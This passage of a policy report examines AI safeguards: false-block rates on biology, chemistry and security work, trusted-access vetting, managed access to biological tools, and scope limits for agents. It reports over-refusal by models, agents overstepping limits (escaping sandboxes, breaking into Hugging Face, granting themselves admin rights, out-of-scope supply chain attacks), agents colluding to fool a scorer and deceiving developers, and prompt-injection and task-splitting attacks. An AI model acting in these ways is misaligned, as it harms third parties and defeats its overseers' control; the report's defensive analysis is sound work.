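False-block rates per session can't be compared directly with rates per request. Anthropic reported false blocks in under 5 percent of Fable 5 sessions, but a per-request rate a hundred times lower could produce a similar figure. If each session contained 100 requests, and each request had an independent 0.05 percent chance of a false block, about 4.9 percent of sessions would include at least one.

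### Biologists and chemists

An average can hide a heavy loss in one profession. The overall false-block rate is

f = w₁·f₁ + w₂·f₂ + …

where each w is a field's share of safe traffic and each f is the false-block rate in that field. If specialist chemistry makes up one request in a thousand, a classifier could block half of it and nothing else, and the overall rate would still be 0.05 percent.

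The 2025 classifiers had a milder form of this problem. They raised the refusal rate on general traffic by 0.38 percentage points but blocked a further 3.4 percent of users' conversations about chemistry. They blocked 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU and 26 percent of those from GPQA, which has much harder scientific questions. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the smaller ones were too weak at chemistry. The probe in the 2026 system, which uses little compute, may bring back some of the problem, since Cunningham and colleagues found that it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

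*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) tested 19 models on protein design with 47 sets of three prompts. The prompts in each set give the same task and differ only in the protein: a harmless human protein, one from a dangerous microbe, and either a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism. Each model's score is Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false-block rate, so a model that refuses everything and a model that refuses nothing both score zero.

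| Model | Refused, harmless protein (percent) | Refused, most dangerous group (percent) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5 | 95.3 | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6 | 100 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9 | 87.7 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9 | 100 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0 | 81.7 | 0.79 |

J gives both error rates equal weight. That matches the expected-loss formula only when p·H equals (1−p)·B, so a regulator who fears a catastrophe could reasonably prefer Opus 4.5 to Grok 4.20, even though Opus 4.5 has the lower score. Preferring Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.5 is harder to justify, because both refused every prompt in the most dangerous group and Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless prompts.

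Anthropic could reply that a stricter filter catches disguised attacks, which the benchmark did not include. The prompts in the most dangerous group also describe legitimate research, so refusing them is not always right. Weidener and colleagues therefore added 15 prompts that any careful model should refuse. All five models in the table refused these every time, including Grok 4.20, which refused almost no harmless work. This is good evidence that a model can refuse plainly worded dangerous requests without blocking much research, but it does not show how well Grok would resist someone trying to deceive it.

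*BioFirewall* (2026) found a similar gap between two models from the same company. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 83 percent of toxin sequences and 38 percent of harmless ones, while Opus 4.8 refused to engage with 76 percent and 7 percent, respectively.

Even a low rate of false blocks can disrupt automated research because, as Weidener and colleagues point out, a refusal at any step stops the whole procedure. If a job has 20 steps and each has a 3 percent chance of a false block, it finishes only 54 percent of the time.

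Anthropic deliberately accepted such losses for Fable 5. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company began with a very broad biology classifier so that it could release the model while it worked on a narrower one. Anthropic admitted that the safeguards were stricter than ideal, according to *Anthropic says these topics are too dangerous to let its Fable 5* (2026). At launch, seconds0 found that the safeguards blocked two college questions whose answers couldn't help anyone make a weapon, one about which senses detect chemicals and another about how muscles recover after exercise.

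These tests show which requests the safeguards block, but nobody has measured how much research was lost as a result. A biologist whose question is blocked may rephrase it, switch to another model or give up, and each would set back the research by a very different amount.

### Security researchers

For biological weapons, a classifier can use the subject of a request as a rough guide to danger, because few people outside a small group of specialists need detailed help with making a pathogen more dangerous. This works poorly in computer security, where defenders and attackers ask for the same things.

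Anthropic therefore looks for other clues. On Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, anyone may search for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write. Opus 5's safeguards block the same search in compiled binaries, the form of a program that a computer runs. The reasoning is that people who own a program usually have its source code, whereas an attacker often has only the binary. This clue is much more reliable than the user's word, but it still lets attackers search open-source software for flaws, and it blocks defenders who have to take apart malicious programs without the source code. Hugging Face's staff were doing this kind of defensive work in July when the safeguards on closed models stopped them.

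Telling a model that a request is authorised may not help either. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* cites a cybersecurity study in which prompts that explicitly stated authorisation led to more refusals, so an honest tester could do better by not mentioning the client's consent. Training a model to trust such statements would help liars as well as honest testers. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. Companies therefore also offer exemptions to professionals whose identity they have checked.

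Security researchers have also complained about cruder mistakes. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks "Hello" in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* describes public bug reports about a session that contained only the word "hello!" and about a refusal to edit the résumé of an application security architect. These complaints are anecdotes, so they don't show how often such mistakes happen.

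Anthropic reported that, in its own tests, Opus 4.8 without safeguards was somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests, but that the two were comparable with safeguards. The safeguards cancelled the improvement for both attackers and defenders.

The expected-loss rule favours a looser cut-off for most cyber requests than for requests about biological weapons, because cyber requests come from far more legitimate users and an ordinary break-in does much less harm than an epidemic. The argument weakens as models improve, because a model that can break into well-defended systems raises H. Anthropic gave this reason for choosing a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1, whose classifiers trigger more often than those on Opus 5.

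### What a standard could specify

A standard could require companies to report both kinds of error, separately for each field, in a clause like this one, whose limits are invented:

- **System:** The provider shall test the complete service that customers use, including every classifier and fallback.
- **Missed misuse:** For each listed danger, the provider shall report the share of harmful requests that receive a useful answer. It shall report plain and disguised requests separately, with the hours that outside testers spent.
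- **False blocks:** For each listed field, including virology, chemistry, medicine and computer security, the provider shall report the share of legitimate requests, and of sessions, that the service refuses or passes to a weaker model. People who work in the field shall write the requests. The provider shall show with 95 percent confidence that no more than 1 percent of requests are affected.
- **Notice:** The service shall tell users when a safeguard has acted, which subject it concerned, and whether a weaker model answered.
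- **Appeal:** A person shall review a disputed block within two working days. The provider shall publish the number of appeals and the share that succeed.

A test for false blocks would need only a few hundred requests. If a service blocks none of 300 legitimate requests, the tester can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate of false blocks is below 1 percent. The requests would have to stay secret, or companies could train their models on them. Weidener and colleagues withheld their 15 most dangerous prompts and published a digital fingerprint of each, so that anyone who later obtains the prompts through approved channels can confirm that they are unchanged.

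Companies could meet the clause with a method Anthropic has already used. Sharma and colleagues set upper limits on false blocks and chose the cut-offs that stopped the most attacks within those limits. Their limits applied to general conversations and to OR-Bench, so a system that blocked 26 percent of hard chemistry questions could pass. A limit for each field would have revealed the problem before release.

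The acceptable rate of false blocks would vary by field. In virology, where missing a dangerous request could be catastrophic, a regulator might accept a rate of 10 percent or more if specialists had another way to get help. In computer security, even 1 percent may be too high, because many people do the work and automated jobs take many steps.

The appeal route has drawbacks. An attacker can learn from the explanation of a block, so the clause requires the service to name the subject but not the words that triggered the safeguard. Many users who are wrongly blocked will rephrase the question or leave instead of appealing, so appeals will undercount false blocks and cannot replace testing. Two days is also too long for someone responding to a break-in, who needs an immediate fallback or permission arranged in advance.

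## Giving verified users restricted capabilities

Under trusted access, an AI company gives restricted capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked, and keeps stricter safeguards for everyone else. These checks help the company decide whom to allow when the wording of a request isn't enough, since a hired security tester and an intruder may ask for the same thing. A security team can go through the checks in advance so that it already has permission when an emergency happens.

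### From application to withdrawal

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* is one such scheme. Suppose a firm that tests mail servers for its clients wants Claude to write working attacks. An administrator applies through an online portal with the firm's legal name, address and registration number, shows a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. The firm must also show that testing is its business. It could use an accreditation from a body such as CREST, or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, for finding a flaw. Anthropic wants evidence it can check independently, so a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

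If Anthropic approves the firm, it assigns a tier, and the firm's administrator chooses which staff get the extra capabilities. The firm needs a second approval to do work for clients. Under that approval, its own staff must run the model, and clients may see only the finished report. Anthropic keeps records of use, and by default its staff review conversations that automated monitors flag. It can narrow or withdraw access if it sees a policy breach. Rejected firms may reapply after seven days.

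Vetting works to the extent that honest professionals pass more often than attackers do. If a is the share of attackers who pass and b is the share of legitimate applicants who pass, then

odds of misuse after vetting = odds before vetting × a/b

Suppose there is one attacker for every 100 legitimate applicants, and vetting approves 2 percent of attackers and 80 percent of legitimate applicants. The approved group then has one attacker for every 4,000 legitimate users. Under the expected-loss rule, helping the unvetted group is worthwhile only if a miss does less than 100 times as much harm as a false block. For the vetted group, the limit rises to 4,000 times. Legitimate applicants who are rejected can still use the public model.

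But attackers can raise their chances by applying repeatedly. Someone who applied every week under a new identity, with a 2 percent chance each time, would have about a 65 percent chance of getting in within a year. Attackers can also avoid the vetting by stealing an approved user's account. OpenAI has therefore required individual members of its scheme to sign in with a passkey stored on a physical device since 1 September 2026, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the company's checks will not prevent all misuse and presents them as one of several safeguards.

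### One model, two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 for the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved users on 1 September 2026. They have identical parameters and differ only in their safeguards, most of all in cybersecurity. In a test of attacks on known flaws in Firefox, with some of the browser's defences removed, Mythos 5.1 produced a working attack in 245 of 250 attempts, and Opus 5 in 131. Anthropic considers Fable 5.1, like Fable 5, no more useful for such work than Opus 4.8.

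Because the two versions have the same parameters, comparing them on legitimate work shows how much the safeguards reduce performance. Anthropic has since released a newer pair. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent on a test of scientific research tasks and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent, and attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. A standard could require every developer that offers a less restricted version to publish this comparison for each field, at little extra expense.

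An attacker whom Anthropic refuses can still try to misuse Fable. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours trying to do so and never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, its testers succeeded by splitting the task into innocent-looking requests and having a weaker model supply the critical steps. Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well without Fable's help, in which case Fable added little.

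Biologists could apply for Mythos 5.1 at its release through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. The Cyber Verification Program added the model on 6 October, along with three tiers:

| Tier | Work it permits | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
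| Red Team | Authorised attempts to break into systems, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids and transfers between banks | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks or mass destruction of data. Anthropic warns that even approved users may run into blocks on work their tier allows.

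The highest tier also includes the members of Project Glasswing, an earlier scheme for selected cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, which Anthropic had extended to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. That figure leaves out those that Anthropic refused or never considered. A standard could require companies to publish applications and refusals as well as admissions.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

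OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber program in February 2026 with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reported that OpenAI later added tiers for people willing to prove more about their work. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* lists identity, risk and intended use among the factors the company considers, and states that approval is not automatic.

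In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Many defenders had faced high refusal rates from frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

In OpenAI's Daybreak project, most defenders start in Blue. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* says Blue covers finding flaws, reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking repairs. Its members use general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. Members of Red get models trained specially for security research. The first new model was GPT-5.6-Cyber, which can find unknown flaws and combine several into one attack, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity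 model*. Anthropic, by contrast, gives its approved users the public model with looser safeguards. Special training may reduce refusals further, but it makes false blocks harder to measure, because a difference in scores could come from either the training or the safeguards.

OpenAI announced these tiers more than three weeks before it released GPT-6 Astra. It gave Astra's full cyber functions first to a small group of testers. It is unclear from that description which organisations they were or whether they came from Daybreak Red. Anthropic's table of results for Mythos 5.2 includes a score for a model called GPT-6 Cyber, so OpenAI may have since built a specialised version of Astra, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

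### Who is left out

Independent researchers can join Anthropic's Defense tier and look for flaws in other companies' products under bug bounty schemes, which pay for reports. They can't join the Red Team tier because it is open only to organisations.

A small testing firm can qualify for the Red Team tier with one recent CVE credit in its own name. Without that or similar proof, it needs at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old, and evidence of client work in the past twelve months. It must also run background checks and control the devices its staff use. A new firm may therefore have to win clients without the tools its established competitors have.

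Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) says AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools, and describes this as a new centre of power. Both companies partly address this by offering the capability inside finished products. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes supplying its models to security companies that already protect other organisations. Anthropic lets any customer on its Enterprise plan scan code with a Mythos model through its Claude Security product. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also promises $35 million in credits for organisations that secure open-source software.

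These offers help a small company that wants somebody to check its software. They are much less useful to a small security firm, which would have to buy the capability from its larger competitors or do without it.

Users outside the United States have a further problem, because Mythos 5.1 was limited at its release to certain American organisations, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that somebody could divert the capability or compel the applicant to share it. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and it reviews every organisation in the Specialized tier together with the US government.

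Approval can also lapse for reasons unrelated to the user. American export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic later restored it for some US organisations with the government's approval. A foreign hospital that relied on such a model could lose access to it during an incident.

Anthropic replies that it is working with the US government to admit more organisations at home and abroad. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* adds that safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release did not yet exist, so the choice was between expanding access gradually and withholding the model. This is a good reason to start with a small group, but a weaker reason to refuse a particular applicant, who may be no riskier than those already admitted. Excluding a firm addresses a real danger if its government could seize the tool, but not if the only objection is that its documents are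 unfamiliar to an American reviewer.

One objection is that users must give up some privacy to get access. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* points out that Anthropic keeps all traffic to these models for 30 days, and that governments may now be able to see data from safety monitoring. A security firm's traffic can include its clients' unpatched vulnerabilities, which would be valuable to anyone who stole the records.

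Anthropic replies that it cannot detect misuse without records. Some customers are already exempt from retention, and the company plans to let others keep the records on infrastructure they control, while automated monitoring continues. That would answer much of the objection for large organisations. Individuals have no such infrastructure and have to send a passport image and a selfie, so they would still have to trust the company.

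### Managed access to biological AI tools

Developers of specialised biological tools can use managed access, which means keeping the code and parameters private and letting approved researchers use the tool on the developer's computers. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has recommended public funding for research into safeguards for these tools. Such safeguards could include reserving some capabilities for certain users. Sellers of synthetic DNA check their customers for similar reasons.

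Managed access fails if people can easily build the tool themselves. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, recalls that biosecurity specialists used to separate the danger of language models, which made knowledge accessible to novices, from that of biological models, which extended what experts could do. An AI agent that writes software blurs this distinction, because it could modify or build a biological tool for someone who lacks the expertise. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, also warns that an agent and a biological tool may together have abilities that don't appear when each is tested alone.

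*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur et al., 2026) measured how well agents can rebuild such tools. The researchers came from AISI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and AISI presented the work in October. They gave each agent the tool's training data, 12 hours on one modest AI chip, and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the tool, but no internet access. Each agent made three attempts under each condition, and the researchers compared every result with the original tool on a single measure.

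They chose three tools: a closed-source program that designs molecules, which they did not name; ProteinMPNN, which proposes a protein sequence for a given shape; and RFdiffusion3, which generates new protein structures. The table gives each agent's average score with the full paper, as a percentage of the original tool's score.

| Agent | Molecule designer | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
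| Claude Opus 5 | 100.7 | 109.5 | 22.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.5 | 90.5 | 99.6 (copied known structures) |
| Kimi K3 | 99.2 | 92.0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 99.9 | 76.7 | 18.2 |

An average attempt cost between $13 and $31, depending on the tool. Rebuilding AlphaFold2, a program that predicts protein structures, had earlier taken dozens of academics. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T are open-weight models, so companies with closed models could not prevent this kind of work by refusing to help. Refusals kept Claude Fable 5 out of the experiment. Refusing to rebuild ProteinMPNN would protect nobody, since anyone can download the original.

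No agent clearly rebuilt RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a lookup table of known protein structures instead of a program that generates new ones. In Opus 5's two best attempts, almost none of the proteins contained a beta sheet, a folded pattern found in 98 of 100 proteins from the original tool. But the original training code also scored zero when the researchers ran it for 12 hours on the same chip, so the agents may have lacked time more than ability.

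The two successes have weaknesses too. The molecule designer most resembles a tool under managed access because its code is closed, but the researchers scored it only on whether its molecules were chemically valid, not on whether they would have any biological effect. ProteinMPNN is public and widely copied, so the agents may have remembered parts of it. An automated judge found signs of recall in 17 of the 24 ProteinMPNN attempts, compared with 3 of the 24 attempts at the molecule designer.

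Publishing less might not help much. For ProteinMPNN, agents averaged 84.5 percent with the abstract alone and 92.2 percent with the full paper. The agents may have recalled ProteinMPNN from their training data, so the difference may not be as small for a tool that wasn't in that data.

Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that keeping a tool's code private does not by itself control access to its capabilities, and they suggest considering controls on the data it learned from. The experiment supplied that data, but an outsider might have to find it. This would be a small obstacle if the tool learned from public protein sequences, but if it learned from years of private laboratory measurements, an agent with the paper would still lack essential data.

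A standard could require any developer that cites managed access as a safeguard to test whether AI agents can rebuild the dangerous capability it restricts. The developer would give the best available agents everything it has published, but none of its private data, and report how close they came and how much the attempt cost. If an agent could rebuild the capability for $30, restricting the original would mostly inconvenience honest researchers.

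### What a common standard could fix

Companies now vet the same people separately and can reach different decisions. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher wrote that Anthropic had approved them instantly but OpenAI had rejected them, even though its identity check had succeeded. OpenAI's support staff said they could not escalate the case. The researcher suspected a software fault, and one complaint does not show how common such faults are. Neither company has to explain a refusal in terms the other would recognise.

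A standard could start with identity assurance levels, which state how thoroughly somebody has checked a person's identity. It could then match each level to a group of capabilities, as in this invented scheme for cybersecurity:

| Capability | Identity check | Evidence of purpose | Decision due within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive analysis | Photo ID matched to a live image | Description of the work | 2 working days |
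| Writing exploits | The same, plus a hardware passkey | A recognised certification, or two credited flaw reports | 10 working days |
| Testing critical systems | The same, plus checks on employer and background | Written authority from the system's operator | 30 working days |

Unlike Anthropic's rules, this scheme would let an individual qualify to write exploits. Anthropic accepts certifications such as OSCP and GPEN as part of the evidence for a team, but these mainly show skill, which a criminal can also have. A record of reporting flaws responsibly is better evidence of purpose, because it shows what the person did after finding them. Admitting individuals would probably let in a few more attackers, so the standard should require companies to publish how often they withdraw access for misuse at each level.

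The next step would be a credential that several developers accept. An accredited checker would verify a person once and issue a digitally signed credential listing their assurance level, professional evidence and the date it expires. Each developer would confirm the signature and decide which capabilities to offer. Researchers would no longer have to send their passport to every AI company, and a small developer could offer trusted access without its own vetting department.

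The drawback of sharing credentials between companies is that a wrongly issued or stolen one could unlock several companies' models, and a wrongful withdrawal could lock an innocent researcher out of all of them. The standard would need a fast way to cancel credentials and an equally fast appeal. Developers could share the result of the identity check but judge suspicious use separately, so that one company's false alarm wouldn't block a user's access to the other companies' models.

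Review deadlines need a rule for what happens when a company misses them. Anthropic aims to decide Red Team applications in two weeks but says high demand is slowing reviews. Automatic approval after a missed deadline would reward attackers who applied when reviewers were busiest. Anthropic takes a safer approach and gives applicants who qualify for a lower tier access to it while the review continues.

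A credential also cannot prove that the owner of a particular mail server agreed to a test. For most Red Team applicants, Anthropic relies on their accreditations or on their confirmation that someone with authority approves each test in advance. The conditional version of the cyberattack clause would require proof of the owner's agreement. A standard could specify what counts as proof, such as a signed permission listing the systems and dates.

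## Keeping AI agents within their authorised scope

A signed permission can list the systems a tester may attack, but an AI agent may do the work, using tools such as a browser or a terminal. Suppose a tester asks an agent to examine one mail server. The agent gets stuck and breaks into the firm that stores the server's backups to look for a password. Neither a request filter nor an identity check would have caught this, because the request and the tester were both legitimate and nobody had asked the agent to break into the firm.

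A standard for agents has to govern actions as well as answers. It needs to define an authorised scope, meaning the systems and data an agent may use and the actions it may take for a task. Scope is in one way easier to enforce than a rule about which requests a model may answer, because a firewall can check a network address against a list of permitted ones.

AI agents can exceed their authorised scope even when nobody has told them to attack anything. Irregular, a security company, built a network for a fictional firm and gave agents routine jobs there, such as researching documents and maintaining backups. In some situations the agents turned to hacking.

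### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began with a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI ran the agents without the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks, in sandboxes (isolated environments) that had no direct internet access. The agents still had to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, an internal server that supplies software packages.

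From 8 July, OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally published. By 13 July they had used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its production workers and download four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents four days later.

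Investigators from two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, used Artifactory as a message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, although they recognised that it was outside their task. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online, but METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

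Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these 22 percent made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. A similar case had occurred in May, when an agent without internet access got a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive and tried to break into Artifactory to reach them. As with the hard-to-open medicine caps, a restriction that blocked legitimate work led to an attempt to get round it. A standard could require operators to check that a task is possible with the permissions given, and to let an agent report failure without losing more marks than it would for cheating.

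### Limiting what an agent can reach

Under least privilege, an agent gets only the permissions its task requires. OpenAI found a small example of an agent with too many permissions. During training, the agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the website had no way to do this. The agent discovered that its browser had full administrative rights over the computer, used them to give itself the same rights, and changed the time. Running the browser without administrative rights would have prevented this. The drawback is that somebody has to predict what a job will need. An agent repairing one program may trace the fault to another that it can't open, and then has to wait for a person.

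An allowlist names the destinations an agent may contact and blocks the rest. This can block useful sources, such as an unlisted forum that explains the error an agent is trying to fix. Even a short list can also permit too much. In the Hugging Face incident, Artifactory was a permitted destination, but it could reach places that the agents couldn't. OpenAI now bars high-risk work from both direct and indirect internet access, and allows it only a cached service for specific jobs. It also removed Artifactory from the research environment, so agents lost a convenient source of software.

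Isolated test environments go further by giving the agent imitation systems to work on, but their realism is limited. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network on which GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research domain in every completed run. The network had no cloud services, real users or human defenders, so the result is weak evidence of how the models would fare against a typical organisation. It still matters for sandboxes, because these models can attack well-protected Windows systems without a planted route in. A misconfigured router in the range also let the models forge connections that appeared to come from inside, so a rule based only on network addresses would have accepted them.

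OpenAI's answer is to put two independent layers of network isolation around high-risk work. If each layer fails in one run in 100, and the failures are unrelated, both fail in one run in 10,000. That sounds safe, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If each of n agents has a chance p of getting out, the chance that at least one does is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each run of an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving its authorised scope, and runs are independent, the chance that at least one of 10,000 runs does so is about 63 percent. This estimate is optimistic, because an agent that finds a way out can post it for the others. A standard that sets a maximum failure rate should therefore apply it to the whole operation, not to a single run.

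Short-lived credentials expire after minutes or hours, so a stolen one soon becomes useless. Long jobs must keep renewing them, however, and a fault in the renewal service can stop everyone's work. The renewal service is also a target. On 26 June, agents that started with a credential shared by many research jobs obtained administrator rights by exploiting an old Artifactory function for renewing credentials.

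If each agent has its own identity, an operator can see what each one did and cut off one without stopping the others. But the operator has to issue and cancel identities for thousands of agents that may exist for only a few hours, and an agent that hands part of its job to another must arrange permission for that agent. This is a modest burden for a large test, but for a small firm with one scheduling assistant, the work may outweigh the assistant's usefulness.

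### Separating instructions from data

An agent can also leave its scope because of a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an attack on ChatGPT Agent devised by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI combined a prompt injection with ordinary software flaws in the agent. About half the time, the attack bypassed OpenAI's AI-based protections and would have let an attacker impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

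*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence called CaMeL that doesn't depend on a model recognising the attack. Suppose a user asks an agent to send the September invoice to the address in their accountant's last email.

1. A privileged model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program: find the email, extract the address, find the invoice, send it.
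2. A quarantined model reads the email and extracts the address. It has no tools, so if the email also contains an order to forward the user's passwords, the model has no means of obeying.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may see it.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks these labels against a security policy. An attacker might have changed the address in the email, so the policy could require the user to confirm any address that isn't in their contacts.

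The email can therefore affect the values in the program but not its steps. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, an agent using CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent.

That trade-off suits agents that handle money or private email. It suits open-ended work less well, because the privileged model writes its program before any of the data has been read, and someone debugging code usually has to finish one step before they know the next. The guarantee also depends on how well people write the policies. If the policies require confirmation too often, users will stop reading the requests. An attacker can also still put false information into a summary without triggering a forbidden action.

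CaMeL would have helped with only part of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI says agents were drawn into the attack partly by messages from other agents, and a system that treated those messages as data would have weakened their influence. But the earliest agents decided on their own to look for a way out, and a privileged model could do the same.

### Instructions, approvals and alarms

Clear instructions are the easiest way to help keep an agent in scope. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments after the incident, adding the instructions and software from its commercial products cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by more than a factor of 100. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 attacking agents, about seven would still have attacked.

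Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI tested it in a simulation with its cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model completed a supply chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install) against targets outside the scope of the test, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally completed an attack.

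The model may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. AISI still considers it possible that Astra would attempt such attacks outside a simulation, and an OpenAI agent had by then broken into Australia's Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block this behaviour.

OpenAI's own test had ranked the two models in the opposite order. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI had built that test around the Hugging Face incident, so the result may mainly show that Astra avoids one known failure. OpenAI cautioned in a 9 September revision of Astra's system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A good score on a scope test is therefore a poor reason to relax a firewall.

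AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine cyber evaluation in which agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. According to OpenAI, the prompt in AISI's runs with GPT-5.6 Sol identified the networks in scope and named several systems that were out of scope, but it did not say how the agents could use the open internet, which they had access to for downloading tools. AISI considers this omission a potential contributing cause.

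Human approval is meant to cover cases that the instructions don't. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. But it got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A standard should define approval as a yes from a named person to a particular action, and count silence or an automatic answer as a no. The system should also withhold the necessary credential until that person agrees, so that access doesn't depend on how the model interprets a reply.

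Having a person approve every action an agent takes is slow. At one minute each, 400 actions take almost seven hours to check, and few people would read the last hundred carefully. If only eight of those actions are irreversible, such as deleting data or publishing code, checking just those takes eight minutes. OpenAI offers a mode in which another model examines actions that need elevated permissions, then blocks them or asks the user. In early tests, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each Hugging Face run that OpenAI examined.

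Logs and alarms work only if somebody acts on them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and to the message board, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after Artifactory had crashed, responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and blocked the known flaws. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

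Under OpenAI's new procedure, teams that receive one of the most severe alerts have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This will interrupt some harmless experiments, but a pause usually only delays the work, so under the expected-loss rule it makes sense to stop on fairly weak suspicion. Detailed logs also have drawbacks, since they take up storage and may contain clients' secrets.

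### What NIST has published

Companies now write these rules separately. CAISI began work on common rules in February 2026 by launching an initiative on agents that act on a user's behalf. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) divides the work into voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work with one another, and research into security and agent identity.

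NIST began by requesting information on agent security by 9 March and comments on a concept paper about identity and authorisation by 2 April. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that NIST also planned listening sessions on obstacles to adopting AI, including in finance. None of these steps set requirements for agents or their operators to meet.

The emphasis also reflects the months before the Hugging Face incident. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes agents that people adopt with confidence and that work securely for their users. A common identity system would help with that and would have made the 1,200 agents easier to trace, but it would not have closed the route through Artifactory. Isolation and the duty to stop after an alarm need separate rules. AISI set out its view of best practice for developers in October.

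### A permission specification for one agent

Suppose a hospital wants an agent to look for security flaws on three of its own servers overnight, and to touch nothing else. An invented specification might read as follows:

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
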